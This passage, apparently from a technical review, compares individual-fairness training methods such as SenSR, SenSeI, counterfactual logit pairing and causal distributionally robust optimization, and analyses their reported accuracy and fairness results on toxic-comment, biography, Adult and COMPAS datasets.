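The penalty's gradual effect depends on how it measures differences in outputs. Yurochkin and Sun's experiments use the mean squared difference in logits, which has no upper limit. If the logits keep growing along a free direction, an exact search would make R(h) infinite, and any positive ρ would force the boundary flat. In practice, the search stops after a set number of steps, so the penalty stays finite. A difference in probabilities can never exceed 1, so a penalty that uses it would stay finite even with an exact search.

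### Could SenSR have the same control?

Two changes to SenSR would remove the causes of the flat boundary. One is to raise the transport cost of sensitive movement (moving a person between A and B) from zero to κ. With a budget of ε, the search can then move only a share ε/κ of the people, so it cannot exploit the gap for everyone at once.

The other change is to mix the ordinary and worst-case losses:

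(1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × worst-case loss.

In the two-position example, both give intermediate results:

| Change to SenSR | Setting | Chance at A | Chance at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge κ, with ε = 0.01 | κ = 0.2 | 73% | 44% |
| | κ = 0.1 | 67% | 50% |
| | κ = 0.06 or less | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed loss, with ε = 0 | α = 0.1 | 73% | 47% |
| | α = 0.2 | 67% | 54% |
| | α = 0.3 or more | 60% | 60% |

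So the flexibility does not come from comparing outputs instead of losses. SenSR lacks it because its metric assigns zero distance to movement in sensitive directions and because its objective contains no ordinary loss. The mixed loss is also a penalty method, because it equals the ordinary loss plus α times the worst-case loss minus the ordinary loss, α(worst-case loss − ordinary loss). Yang and colleagues write adversarial training in this form, with a weight of 1.

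The mixed loss is the cleaner of the two changes because it leaves the fair metric alone. Penalizing sensitive movement alters that metric, which is supposed to express a judgement about who is comparable. An employer who raised κ to gain accuracy would in effect be saying that a change of gender makes two applicants less alike. With ρ or α, the metric keeps its meaning, and the weight sets how much unfairness the employer will accept. But the mixed loss still misses the cases SenSR misses, such as the surgeon whose biography is classified as "nurse" or "dentist" depending on the pronouns.

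Yurochkin and Sun varied only the radius when they examined SenSR's flexibility, and Wicker and colleagues report one SenSR result per dataset. The closest test of counting sensitive movement toward the distance is the sentiment experiment by Yurochkin and colleagues, which included robust training with Euclidean distance, where sensitive movement counts in full. The race gap for that method fell between those of ordinary training and SenSR. This fits the idea that counting sensitive movement gives intermediate fairness, but it is only one setting, and no one varied how much the movement counts to measure fairness between the two extremes.

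Garg and colleagues tried something close to a mixed loss by adding copies of comments with substituted identity words to the training data and keeping the original labels. This reduced the average change in predicted toxicity only from 0.140 to 0.127, while CLP reduced it to 0.007 at ρ = 1. However, they chose the substitutions at random, and searching for the worst ones would have given the model harder examples.

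A penalty is easier to adjust, but it does not reduce the number of settings. SenSeI has all of SenSR's settings, including step counts and step sizes for both stages of the search, plus ρ. The right value of ρ also varies between tasks. Yurochkin and Sun used 5 for toxic comments and occupations but 40 for income, after a grid search on a separate split of the data. For toxic comments, they set ε to zero in both methods and skipped the second stage of the search, so ρ was SenSeI's main control over fairness.

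A weighted objective can also include several goals. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes methods with separate weights for individual and group fairness. Varying these weights traces the best available combinations of accuracy, individual fairness and group fairness. Sometimes both kinds of fairness improve together.

### The same choice in adversarial robustness

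CLP adapts adversarial logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed in 2018 to defend against adversarial attacks on images. Their method finds the altered image with the highest loss, then penalises the distance between its logits and those of the original. It also combines the ordinary and worst-case losses, with a weight α.

TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), is closer to SenSeI. It adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on the largest difference between the model's outputs for an image and for any altered version within a fixed limit. Zhang and colleagues justify this by splitting the error under attack into images the model already gets wrong and images it gets right that lie close enough to the boundary for an attack to succeed. The ordinary loss targets the first kind of error and the penalty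 targets the second.

They varied the penalty's weight on CIFAR-10:

| Weight of the penalty | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On handwritten digits, the same range of weights raised accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.25 points. How much accuracy a stronger penalty sacrifices therefore depends heavily on the task.

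Zhang and colleagues also used a larger network to compare TRADES with the worst-case training of Mądry and colleagues and with an earlier method by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio. The penalty in the earlier method compares the output for the altered image with the label, so the method mixes ordinary and worst-case loss, like the mix suggested above for SenSR.

| CIFAR-10, larger network | Unaltered images | Under attack |
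|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss only | 87.3% | 47.0% |
| Ordinary loss plus penalty against the label | 85.3% | 45.9% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 88.6% | 49.1% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.9% | 56.6% |

TRADES at weight 1 beat the other two methods on both measures. The mix did slightly worse than the worst-case loss alone, which suggests that comparing outputs has a benefit besides control. But the table includes only one version of the mix, so it does not show how well the mix would do at its best weight.

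Yang and colleagues reached a similar result for rotations and shifts. They tested each CIFAR-10 image under 775 combinations and counted it as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. Worst-case training scored 71.2%. The ordinary loss with a TRADES-style penalty scored 77.3%, though its accuracy on unaltered images was about one point lower. They chose the penalty's weight by its score on the test images, which biases the comparison in the penalty's favor, but they found that a wide range of weights gave better results than training without the penalty. Yurochkin and Sun cite this study to support their own finding that SenSeI produced more consistent predictions than SenSR on toxic comments.

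The penalty in TRADES does not use labels, so later work could extend it to unlabeled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) adds such images to the objective and labels them with the predictions of an ordinarily trained model.

One drawback of searching for a difference in outputs is that the search cannot move if it starts at the original input. The difference there is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero. TRADES avoids this by first adding a little random noise to the input. SenSeI's search also needs a small perturbation, because its squared difference in logits has the same zero gradient at the start. If the search makes too little progress, the penalty will be small even though the model is still unfair, and an audit that uses the same search will miss the problem too. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation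 and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines a related problem in image classifiers, where TRADES can make a model look more robust than it is.

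## Measured accuracy and fairness of the two approaches

Yurochkin and Sun write that their penalty, SenSeI, has "superior empirical performance" to worst-case training. They compared it with SenSR, a worst-case training method, on three tasks. SenSeI did better at detecting toxic comments and about equally well at predicting occupations from biographies. On the Adult income data, it did better on some fairness measures but worse on another, and it was less accurate.

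### How the tests worked

In the two text tasks, BERT turned each text into 768 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units classified the result. Yurochkin and Sun fine-tuned BERT themselves for the biographies, but for the comments they downloaded a version already fine-tuned on comments from the same dataset. They applied fair training only to the classifier network. They ran each method ten times, training on a random 70% of the data and testing on the rest. On Adult, a network with 100 hidden units used the census features directly.

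Many toxic comments in the training data mention gay people, Muslims and other groups, so an ordinary classifier learns to treat a word like "gay" as a sign of toxicity. To measure this, Yurochkin and Sun took every test comment that contained one of 50 identity words and made 49 more versions by swapping in each of the other words. Prediction consistency is the share of comments for which the classifier gives all 50 versions the same label. The counterfactual token fairness score, which they also used, is the standard deviation of the predicted chance of toxicity across the 50 versions, averaged over comments. It reflects changes in the prediction that are too small to alter the label.

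The occupation data consist of about 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations. Each test biography had only one altered version, with the pronouns, title and name changed to the other gender, so high consistency is easier to reach than on the comments. The tests on Adult came from the SenSR paper. One changes a person's gender and race in every combination, and the other changes only whether the person is listed as a husband or a wife.

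| Task | Method | Balanced accuracy | Prediction consistency | Spouse consistency | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Ordinary training | 80.7% | 62.1% ± 1.4 | | 0.081 |
| | Logit pairing (CLP) | 79.5% | 76.3% ± 4.8 | | 0.056 |
| | SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% ± 4.4 | | 0.059 |
| | SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% ± 4.3 | | 0.052 |
| Biographies | Ordinary training | 84.2% | 94.2% ± 0.1 | | 0.120 |
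| | Logit pairing (CLP) | 84.1% | 97.4% ± 0.1 | | 0.087 |
| | SenSR | 84.2% | 97.6% ± 0.1 | | 0.087 |
| | SenSeI | 84.3% | 97.7% ± 0.1 | | 0.086 |
| Adult income | Ordinary training | 82.9% | 86.5% | 84.8% | 0.179 |
| | Projection | 82.7% | 100% | 86.8% | 0.145 |
| | Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 84.1% | 80.7% | 0.082 |
| | SenSR | 78.9% | 98.4% | 93.4% | 0.068 |
| | SenSeI | 76.8% | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0.043 |

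For the comments task, the group gap is the standard deviation of accuracy across nine identity groups. For the other two tasks, it is the root-mean-square difference between men's and women's true positive rates across classes.

### Toxic comments and biographies

All three fair methods made the toxicity classifier more consistent, but none eliminated the inconsistency. With ordinary training, 38% of the comments got a different verdict for at least one identity word. SenSR reduced this to 27% and SenSeI to 23%, and each lowered balanced accuracy by one to two points.

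SenSeI's lead of 4.4 points over SenSR is about as large as the spread between runs. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022) report the same figures for SenSeI in *Domain Adaptation meets Individual Fairness. And they get along*, and describe the spreads as standard deviations over ten runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the noise, so the standard error of the difference is about 1.9 points, and the lead is 2.3 times that. The lead is probably real, though the ten random splits share much of their data, which makes the true uncertainty larger. The token fairness scores are stronger evidence. They were 0.029 for SenSeI and 0.043 for SenSR, each with a standard deviation of 0.005, so they differ by about six standard errors.

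SenSeI did not clearly beat counterfactual logit pairing (CLP), which had a consistency only one point lower and a token fairness score of 0.032. CLP does not search for the worst substitution, yet its average consistency was higher than SenSR's at nearly the same accuracy. On this task, penalising differences in outputs seems to have mattered more than finding the worst altered input. Yurochkin and Sun expected SenSeI's search to help with words that training had not covered.

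On biographies, SenSeI and SenSR both cut the share whose predicted occupation changed from 5.8% with ordinary training to about 2.4%, without losing accuracy. The two methods differ by one biography in a thousand, too little to matter in practice. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender stops the network from relying on accidental links between gender and occupation. They also found that consistency rose with the penalty weight ρ while accuracy held steady. The accuracy comparison with ordinary training is slightly uneven because the ordinary network used a learning rate one-tenth of the others'.

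### Income

The Adult comparison is the least controlled of the three. Yurochkin and Sun ran only SenSeI and copied the figures for every other method from the SenSR paper. SenSeI trained for 200,000 batches with a radius ε of 0.01, while SenSR trained for 12,000 batches with a radius of 0.001. The second stage of SenSeI's search could move each feature by about 0.05, compared with 0.004 for SenSR. Because that stage alters ordinary features as well as sensitive ones, the larger movement could by itself explain part of SenSeI's lower accuracy and smaller gender gap.

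Yurochkin and Sun give no spreads for SenSeI on this dataset, but Yurochkin and colleagues give standard errors for SenSR. SenSeI's lead of 1.1 points in spouse consistency could easily be due to chance, since SenSR's standard error on that measure is 1.2 points. Three other differences are much larger than SenSR's standard errors. SenSeI's balanced accuracy is 2.1 points lower (standard error 0.3), its gender gap is 0.025 smaller (standard error 0.004), and its gender-and-race consistency is 2.1 points lower (standard error rounds to zero). The race gap was almost the same for both methods, at 0.054 for SenSeI and 0.055 for SenSR, compared with 0.089 for ordinary training.

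Projection's ranking depends heavily on the measure. The network does not receive the gender and race entries, so changing them cannot affect its output, and its consistency under those changes is 100% by construction. It also kept nearly all of its accuracy. But projection removed only a fifth of the gender gap and raised spouse consistency by only two points, because other features still reveal a good deal about gender.

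Yurochkin and colleagues conclude that SenSR does more than ignore the sensitive subspace. This is a little puzzling, because on Adult the search barely changed anyone's data outside that subspace, and projection could also have produced a network that simply ignored the subspace. The extreme inputs from the first stage of the search may have made the network rely less on other features too. That would fit SenSR's balanced accuracy, which is 3.8 points below projection's.

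Adversarial debiasing is competitive if the only aim is to narrow the gender gap. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the gap by 0.097 and balanced accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. SenSR reduced them by 0.111 and 4.0 points, and SenSeI by 0.136 and 6.1 points. But adversarial debiasing also reduced individual fairness. CoCL, another group-fairness method in the SenSR paper, developed by De-Arteaga and co-authors, reduced the gap only to 0.163, at a balanced accuracy of 79.0%.

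### One setting is not a whole curve

A method with an adjustable trade-off should be judged over its whole range. Yurochkin and Sun plotted accuracy against fairness for SenSeI and CLP on both text tasks, and SenSeI had the better token fairness score at every penalty weight. They reported only one setting for SenSR. The lack of other settings matters less on toxic comments, because SenSR and SenSeI had almost the same accuracy. On Adult, the paper reports SenSeI only at ρ = 40, so it does not show how fair SenSeI would be with a smaller ρ, at SenSR's balanced accuracy of 78.9%.

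The search settings also make the toxicity result harder to interpret. With ε = 0 and no second stage, both methods moved comments only within the 25-dimensional sensitive subspace, where neither ε nor the multiplier λ limited them. The program's ten steps of size 0.1 instead limited each move to roughly one unit along each direction, so more steps would have changed the training without changing ε. The experiment therefore compares the two objectives fairly under the same short search, but neither method came close to the worst case its theory describes.

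Another weakness is the overlap between training and testing. For each run on toxic comments, Yurochkin and Sun built the fair metric from a random 25 of the 50 identity words, then tested on all 50. They did not report results for the unseen words alone, which would have been more informative because Garg and colleagues found that CLP had little effect on words outside its training list. On biographies, the metric came from swapping pronouns, and the test swapped pronouns again but added names and titles. On Adult, the sensitive subspace includes the gender and race entries that one of the tests changes.

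The spouse test is more independent, because the sensitive subspace does not directly include "husband" or "wife". But the subspace includes a direction that predicts gender from the remaining features, and being listed as a husband or wife is one of the best predictors of gender.

The experiments support calling SenSeI "superior" to SenSR for toxic comments, where it did better on nearly every fairness measure at a similar accuracy. They don't support this for biographies, and on Adult SenSeI makes a different compromise between accuracy and fairness, not a better one.

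### Effects on groups

SenSR and SenSeI both reduced the group gaps on all three tasks, though neither aims at equal treatment of groups on average. In the 2022 study, Mukherjee and colleagues took the lower of the two genders' accuracies for each occupation, then averaged over occupations. This average was 77.9% with ordinary training, 79.9% with CLP, and 80.2% with either SenSR or SenSeI.

On toxic comments, they measured how often a classifier correctly passes a harmless comment, giving each identity group equal weight. SenSeI scored 83.5% (standard deviation 1.7 points) and SenSR 81.5% (1.1 points), and they judged SenSeI "slightly better overall". This is not a separate replication. Yurochkin and Sun are among the authors, and the figures probably come from the same trained models as the earlier paper's, because the balanced accuracies match to the last printed digit.

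Their explanation is that some groups are rare in the training data or appear there mostly with one label. A classifier learns a link between group and label that fails when the mix of people changes. Individual fairness training removes that link, which improves accuracy on the new population if comparable texts really do deserve the same label.

Yurochkin and other researchers later found a similar benefit in *Fairness Evaluation in Text Classification* (2023), a study of how practitioners judge fairness. They fine-tuned three versions of BERT to detect toxic comments, one with ordinary training, one with SenSeI from the inFairness package, and one with group-fairness constraints. Each kind of fair training improved both the individual and the group fairness measures. Adversarial debiasing on the Adult dataset shows that fair training doesn't always improve both, at least when it targets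 only the group measure.

### Results from other researchers

Independent comparisons of the two methods are rare. Zhao and Ng (2026) made the most direct one in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, running both methods on the Adult dataset with the same network of 256 hidden units. They counted a violation when a person's predicted chance of a high income differed by more than half a percentage point from a weighted average for similar people.

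| Method | Balanced accuracy | Share of people with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| Zhao and Ng's penalty | 73.7% | 18.1% |

SenSeI improved fairness and reduced accuracy, as in the original Adult results, but the drop in accuracy was larger, at 5.7 points. Zhao and Ng's own penalty, which increases with each person's distance from that local average, was as fair as SenSeI and more accurate. However, they chose the penalty's weight from 13 values to match SenSeI's violation rate, while SenSR and SenSeI ran with default settings on a single split of the data.

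Zhao and Ng's set-up also differs in ways that limit the comparison. They left gender and race out of the inputs and projected out the main directions that separate the groups before training, so SenSR and SenSeI had less unfairness left to correct. Their measure also favours models whose predictions vary little from person to person, whatever the reason. Differences in opposite directions can cancel, so someone with a predicted chance of 50% counts as treated perfectly consistently even if their two neighbours have 0% and 100%.

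*iFlipper* (2022) introduces a method that changes some training labels so that similar people have matching ones, and compares it with SenSR on Adult. In that run, SenSR had a gender-and-race consistency of 99.0% and a spouse consistency of 94.5%. This spouse consistency is the same as SenSeI's in the original comparison, so on this measure two runs of SenSR by different teams differ by as much as SenSR and SenSeI did there. SenSR's plain accuracy was 83.6%, against 78.7% in the SenSR paper, which suggests that the teams trained the model differently. The class-balanced batches in the SenSR paper may be one reason, since they usually lower plain accuracy.

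The choice of metric can also change the ranking. Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) trained SenSR on Adult with a metric learned by their EXPLORE algorithm and report that this version beat the original SenSR in almost every respect. Removing gender from the classifier's inputs further improved gender-and-race consistency, but accuracy, spouse consistency and the group measures were better with gender included. A better metric might therefore improve SenSR's results as much as switching to SenSeI would.

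Other papers reuse the tests without comparing the two objectives. *Post-processing for Individual Fairness* (2021) adjusts the predictions of already trained models on the same biographies and comments. *Fairness Through Matching* (2025) uses the consistency measure to compare methods for group fairness. The 2026 review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* notes that language and vision tasks are largely missing from work on both kinds of fairness, and that only 56% of the methods it covers have public code. It also found very little research on how much computing time such training takes.

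### Current language models

There seem to be no published tests of SenSR or SenSeI on current generative language models. The original experiments used BERT, which dates from 2018, and fair training changed only a small classifier on top of it. Generative models are harder to test because their answers can vary even when the input stays the same. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) shows this difficulty in models that rate call-centre staff. When the researchers changed identity details, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed 10.6% of its judgements and DeepSeek-R1 changed 10.9%. But DeepSeek-R1 had a baseline instability of 9.0%, while Claude 3.5 Haiku had none. Similar scores can therefore reflect bias in one model and mostly randomness in another. Asking the models to be fair generally shifted the measures by only 2 to 6 points.

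Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the closest training experiment in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 10,000 conversations that never mention a person. They then applied reinforcement learning, using a separate reward model to score the answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and should get equivalent answers. Without a fairness term, reinforcement learning made the answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups. One cause was the reward model, which scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

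Demir and colleagues tried four remedies, all of which use fixed pairs of prompts instead of searching for the worst variant. One of them, Response Matching, is close to CLP and SenSeI. It adds a penalty when the model's probabilities for the next word differ between the two prompts. This worked well on tests with yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers, but much less well on open-ended questions. The two answers would start out alike and then diverge, with the model adding short remarks about the person's race or gender. The penalty also applies to harmless differences, such as "she" in one answer and "he" in the other.

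The best remedy for open-ended answers compared their quality instead of their wording. It took the answers written for one group, swapped the words that refer to race or gender, and had the reward model score them under the other group's prompt. Training then reduced the gap between the average scores of the original and swapped answers. Three language models used as judges rated the results higher than those of any other method, mainly because the advice and tone changed less between groups. All four remedies slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but the model still became more biased than it was at the start.

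## When worst-case training turns into a penalty

SenSR and SenSeI behaved differently in these tests, but worst-case training and penalties are sometimes the same method. For many linear models, the worst loss over a Wasserstein ball equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the model's weights. A newer result covers fair metrics based on causal models.

### A norm instead of a search

A linear model gives input x the score θᵀx. Suppose that moving a person costs ‖x − x′‖, a distance rather than the squared distance in SenSR, and that the ball has radius δ. (This δ is a distance, not the fairness threshold in DRF and DIF.) Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, proved that, for many common losses,

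max_{P : W(P, P_n) ≤ δ} E_P[ℓ(θ; z)] = (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(θ; x_i, y_i) + δ · L · ‖θ‖_*.

L is the steepest slope of the loss as a function of the score, and it equals 1 for logistic loss. The dual norm ‖θ‖_* is the largest change in score that a move of length 1 can cause. The right-hand side is regularised training, which discourages large model weights and is a standard remedy for overfitting. According to the survey *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), the radius of the ball is the penalty's weight, and the transport cost determines the penalty's form.

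One half of the proof shows that the average loss rises by at most δL‖θ‖_*, because a move of length 1 changes the loss by at most L‖θ‖_* and the average move is at most δ. Approaching that limit takes an odd kind of shift, in which fewer and fewer people move further and further. Suppose every training example has the label "invite" and a score of 2, with ‖θ‖_* = 1 and δ = 0.1. Moving everyone by 0.1 raises the average logistic loss by only 0.012. Moving 1% of them by 10 raises it by 0.079, and moving 0.1% of them by 100 raises it by 0.098, close to the limit of 0.1.

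The formula therefore requires unbounded features and a loss that approaches its steepest slope far from the data. It also requires an infinite transport cost for changing a label. If the features are bounded, the penalty is still an upper bound on the rise in loss, but the true rise may be much smaller. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also cover neural networks, for which a penalty only approximates the worst case.

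For a model with weights 3 and 4, the choice of distance has this effect:

| Distance between two people | Dual norm | Penalty at δ = 0.1, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the changes in each feature | Largest weight, 4 | 0.4 |
| Largest change in any feature | Sum of the weights, 7 | 0.7 |

The sum of absolute weights is also the penalty in the Lasso, a regression method. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues credit El Ghaoui and Lebret with the first result of this kind, which links robust least-squares regression to a penalty on the size of the weights.

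With a fair metric, the dual norm makes weight on sensitive features more expensive, as in the earlier linear example with squared costs.

### Twins in a causal model

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi extended these results in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models*, which they first presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. A structural causal model has one equation for each feature. The equation computes the feature from whatever influences it, plus a noise term U for everything the model leaves out. Their example has gender G (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), education E and income I:

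E = G + U_E

I = G + 2E + U_I.

For a man with E = 1 and I = 1, the equations give U_E = 0 and U_I = −2. We find his counterfactual twin by keeping both noise terms, setting G to 0 and recomputing the rest. The twin is a woman with E = 0 and I = −2, the person he would have been as a woman if the model is right.

An ordinary distance that adds the differences in education and income puts the twins 4 apart. It also exaggerates small changes. If educational talent, U_E, rises by 0.05, income also rises by 0.1, so the distance is 0.15. The example treats people as similar only if they are less than 0.1 apart, so this small difference in talent would make two people dissimilar.

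Ehyaei and colleagues therefore define a causally fair dissimilarity function by two requirements. The distance between a person and any twin must be zero, and a small enough change to the non-sensitive noise terms must produce only a small distance. They proved that any such function that also obeys the triangle inequality depends only on the non-sensitive noise terms. The reason is that a detour through a twin adds nothing to the distance, so the sensitive attribute cannot matter. For their main theorems they use

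d(x, x′) = ‖u(x) − u(x′)‖,

where u(x) lists the non-sensitive noise terms of person x. In the example, the twins are now 0 apart, and the small change in educational talent counts as 0.05.

In a linear causal model, twins always differ in the same direction, as in SenSR. But a classifier trained to predict gender may not find that direction, because it learns which combination of features best predicts gender rather than how gender changes them. Here, being a man adds 1 to education and 3 to income, while the best predictor of gender from those two features is income minus education. Ignoring differences in the classifier's direction and in gender itself reduces the straight-line distance between the twins only from 3.16 to 2.83. FACE would find the right direction if someone could supply pairs of twins as its comparable examples.

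The causal metric can rule out a real qualification, just as a projection that removes experience can. It treats the man's extra education as an effect of his gender, so an employer may not count it in his favour.

### Duality with twins at distance zero

Twins are different points at distance zero, which many duality theorems do not allow, so Ehyaei and colleagues proved a version for causal metrics. Let x_{i,a} be the twin of person i whose sensitive attribute has the value a. The worst-case loss equals

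inf_{λ ≥ 0} { λδ^p + (1/n) Σ_i sup_a ℓ_λ(x_{i,a}, y_i) },

where

ℓ_λ(x, y) = sup_Δ { ℓ(θ; x^Δ, y) − λ‖Δ‖^p }.

Here x^Δ is person x after we add Δ to the non-sensitive noise terms and recompute the features. The ball limits the average of d^p to δ^p, so when p = 2, SenSR's radius ε corresponds to δ².

The search can switch to any twin without penalty, and further changes incur a penalty weighted by λ. This resembles SenSR's two-stage search, but if gender has two values, the unpenalized stage only has to compare two people and needs no gradient steps.

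The proof by Zhang, Yang and Gao allows zero distances between different points, so it also covers SenSR, but Ehyaei and colleagues list it among the proofs that rule out such distances. The need for a new theorem is therefore less clear than they suggest. The useful part of their theorem is how it separates twins from all other changes.

*Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces* (2023) uses a related definition that limits how far each person can move, rather than how far people move on average. The permitted changes form a small region around each of a person's twins. A model that meets the paper's fairness condition is both counterfactually fair, meaning that it treats twins alike, and robust to small changes, but a model with both properties does not always meet the condition.

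### The worst case in closed form

If both the causal model and the classifier are linear, the search over noise terms disappears. With p = 1, a sensitive attribute of limited range and the same conditions on the loss as before, the worst-case loss is

(1/n) Σ_i sup_a ℓ(θ; x_{i,a}, y_i) + δ · L · ‖θ_X‖_*.

The first part is the average loss when each person is replaced by their worst-off twin. The second is a norm penalty on θ_X, which contains the total effect of each non-sensitive noise term on the score. In the example, each unit of U_E raises education by 1 and income by 2, so its total effect is θ_E + 2θ_I. The total effect of U_I is θ_I.

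Suppose a lender's only training example is the man above, with the label "approve". The lender uses logistic loss, δ is 0.05, and the distance adds up the changes in the two noise terms.

| Model's score | Man's score | Twin's score | Ordinary loss | Worst twin's loss | Norm penalty | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | −2 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.10 | 2.23 |
| Income, plus 3 for women | 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

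The first model doesn't use gender, yet it gives the twins very different scores because gender affects income. The second model has to use gender to undo that effect. A linear model without access to gender could give twins equal scores only by subtracting 3 points per unit of education for every point it adds per unit of income. It would then give lower scores to people with more educational talent, since the total effect of U_E would be −3 + 2 = −1.

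For squared error with p = 2, the same pattern holds after taking square roots. The worst-case root-mean-square error is the error on the worst twins plus δ‖θ_X‖_*. If the sensitive attribute could take any value, the worst case would be infinite unless the attribute's total effect on the score were zero. Ehyaei and colleagues point out that real attributes always have a limited range.

In the closed form, worst-case training resembles a penalty method, because the loss on the worst twin is the ordinary loss plus the extra loss from switching twins. This extra loss acts as a fairness penalty with a fixed weight of 1. The radius δ multiplies only the norm, so it does not let the user directly set how much unequal treatment of twins to accept. Giving the extra loss its own weight, as in the mixed loss described earlier, would provide that control. The weighted penalty would still compare losses,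 whereas SenSeI's penalty compares outputs.

### Nonlinear models and adversarial training

For nonlinear models, Ehyaei and colleagues give an approximation for small δ. It requires a smooth loss, smooth causal equations, noise terms with a limited range and p ≥ 2:

(1/n) Σ_i sup_a ℓ(θ; x_{i,a}, y_i) + δ · [(1/n) Σ_i sup_a ‖∇ℓ(θ; x_{i,a}, y_i)‖_*^q]^{1/q}.

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how fast the loss changes with the non-sensitive noise terms, and q = p/(p − 1). With p = 2, the second part is δ times the root-mean-square gradient norm, similar to the corresponding term in the formula for ordinary Wasserstein training. Training can penalise this norm directly instead of taking many search steps for each example.

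The theorem's error bound of order δ² does not always hold. The first part of the formula uses the twin with the highest loss and the second uses the twin with the steepest slope, and these can be different twins. Suppose one twin has a constant loss of 1 and the other has a loss of u, where u is a noise term that starts at 0 and can't exceed 2. The formula gives 1 + δ. But small moves leave the second twin's loss below 1, and moving a few people further raises the average by at most δ²/4. The formula is therefore an upper estimate in general. It is accurate to first order when the same twin has both the highest loss and the steepest slope, as with logistic loss and a linear model.

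Another of their results connects the distributional problem to adversarial training with a shared budget. Split each of the n training examples into K equal copies, and let the search move each copy to a single new point. If the sensitive attribute has finitely many values and the loss grows no faster than the transport cost, up to constants, then

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ adversarial loss + C/(nK),

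where C does not depend on K. The gap exists because the true worst case may split one example's probability between destinations, as happened with Greg's résumé. More copies allow finer splits. With tens of thousands of examples the gap is usually small even at K = 1, so moving each example to one place loses little.

### Results on Adult, COMPAS and artificial data

Ehyaei and colleagues tested their method, CDRO, with logistic regression on the Adult census data, the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, and artificial data from a linear causal model. Gender was the sensitive attribute in both real datasets. They compared CDRO with ordinary training, adversarial training with a non-causal distance, and a method by Ross and co-authors that trains a model so that a small change in a person's features can lead to a favourable decision.

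The main measure is the unfair area, the share of people for whom someone within a given causal distance gets a different decision. At distance zero, it counts only people whose twins get a different decision. A separate measure counts people whose decision can change through small shifts in non-sensitive features alone. The table gives averages over 100 random seeds.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Unfair area at 0.05 | Twins treated differently | Changed by other shifts of 0.05 |
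|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Ordinary | 79% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| | Adversarial | 79% | 6% | 4% | 3% |
| | Ross | 78% | 6% | 3% | 3% |
| | CDRO | 73% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 68% | 26% | 22% | 4% |
| | Adversarial | 67% | 20% | 16% | 4% |
| | Ross | 67% | 33% | 30% | 4% |
| | CDRO | 66% | 5% | 1% | 4% |
| Artificial | Ordinary | 69% | 40% | 38% | 15% |
| | Adversarial | 67% | 20% | 19% | 11% |
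| | Ross | 69% | 44% | 43% | 18% |
| | CDRO | 66% | 4% | 3% | 2% |

On COMPAS, CDRO cut the unfair area from 26% to 5% and lost two points of accuracy, which is a good trade. The pattern is similar on the artificial data, where the labels depend on the sensitive attribute, so a model that treats twins alike has to lose some accuracy.

The Adult result is much weaker. CDRO lost six points of accuracy and reduced the unfair area by about one point, though Ehyaei and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as slight. About three-quarters of the people in Adult have low incomes. Unless preprocessing changed that proportion, a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be about 75% accurate and have no unfair area, beating CDRO on both measures. CDRO was also slightly less robust to other small shifts on Adult, which Ehyaei and colleagues attribute to a linear causal model that fits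 the data poorly.

On the two real datasets, all the improvement came from treating twins alike, and the share of decisions that other small shifts could change did not fall. Training on each person's worst twin, without a Wasserstein ball, might therefore have done as well, but the experiments did not test this. They also left out SenSR and SenSeI. None of the three methods compared with CDRO is designed for individual fairness, and the unfair area uses the same causal metric that CDRO trains on, so the results do not show how CDRO compares with other fair methods.

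### Where the causal model comes from

Ehyaei and colleagues took the causal graphs for the real datasets from earlier work by Nabi and Shpitser and estimated the strength of each link from the data. In the Adult model, sex affects only education and working hours. Marital status does not depend on sex or even age, so a person and their twin always have the same marital status. A classifier could use marital status as a clue to sex and still treat every pair of twins alike. In the COMPAS model, race is an ordinary feature, so the metric counts a difference in race as a real difference between defendants.

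More data cannot always correct such a model. Suppose gender and a test result of +1 or −1 are each decided by a fair coin. In one causal model, changing someone's gender leaves the result alone. In another, it reverses the result's sign. Both models produce the same data and predict the same averages if gender were assigned at random, but they give each person a different twin. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2023) showed in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness* that neither observations nor experiments are generally enough to learn a causal fair metric without further assumptions.

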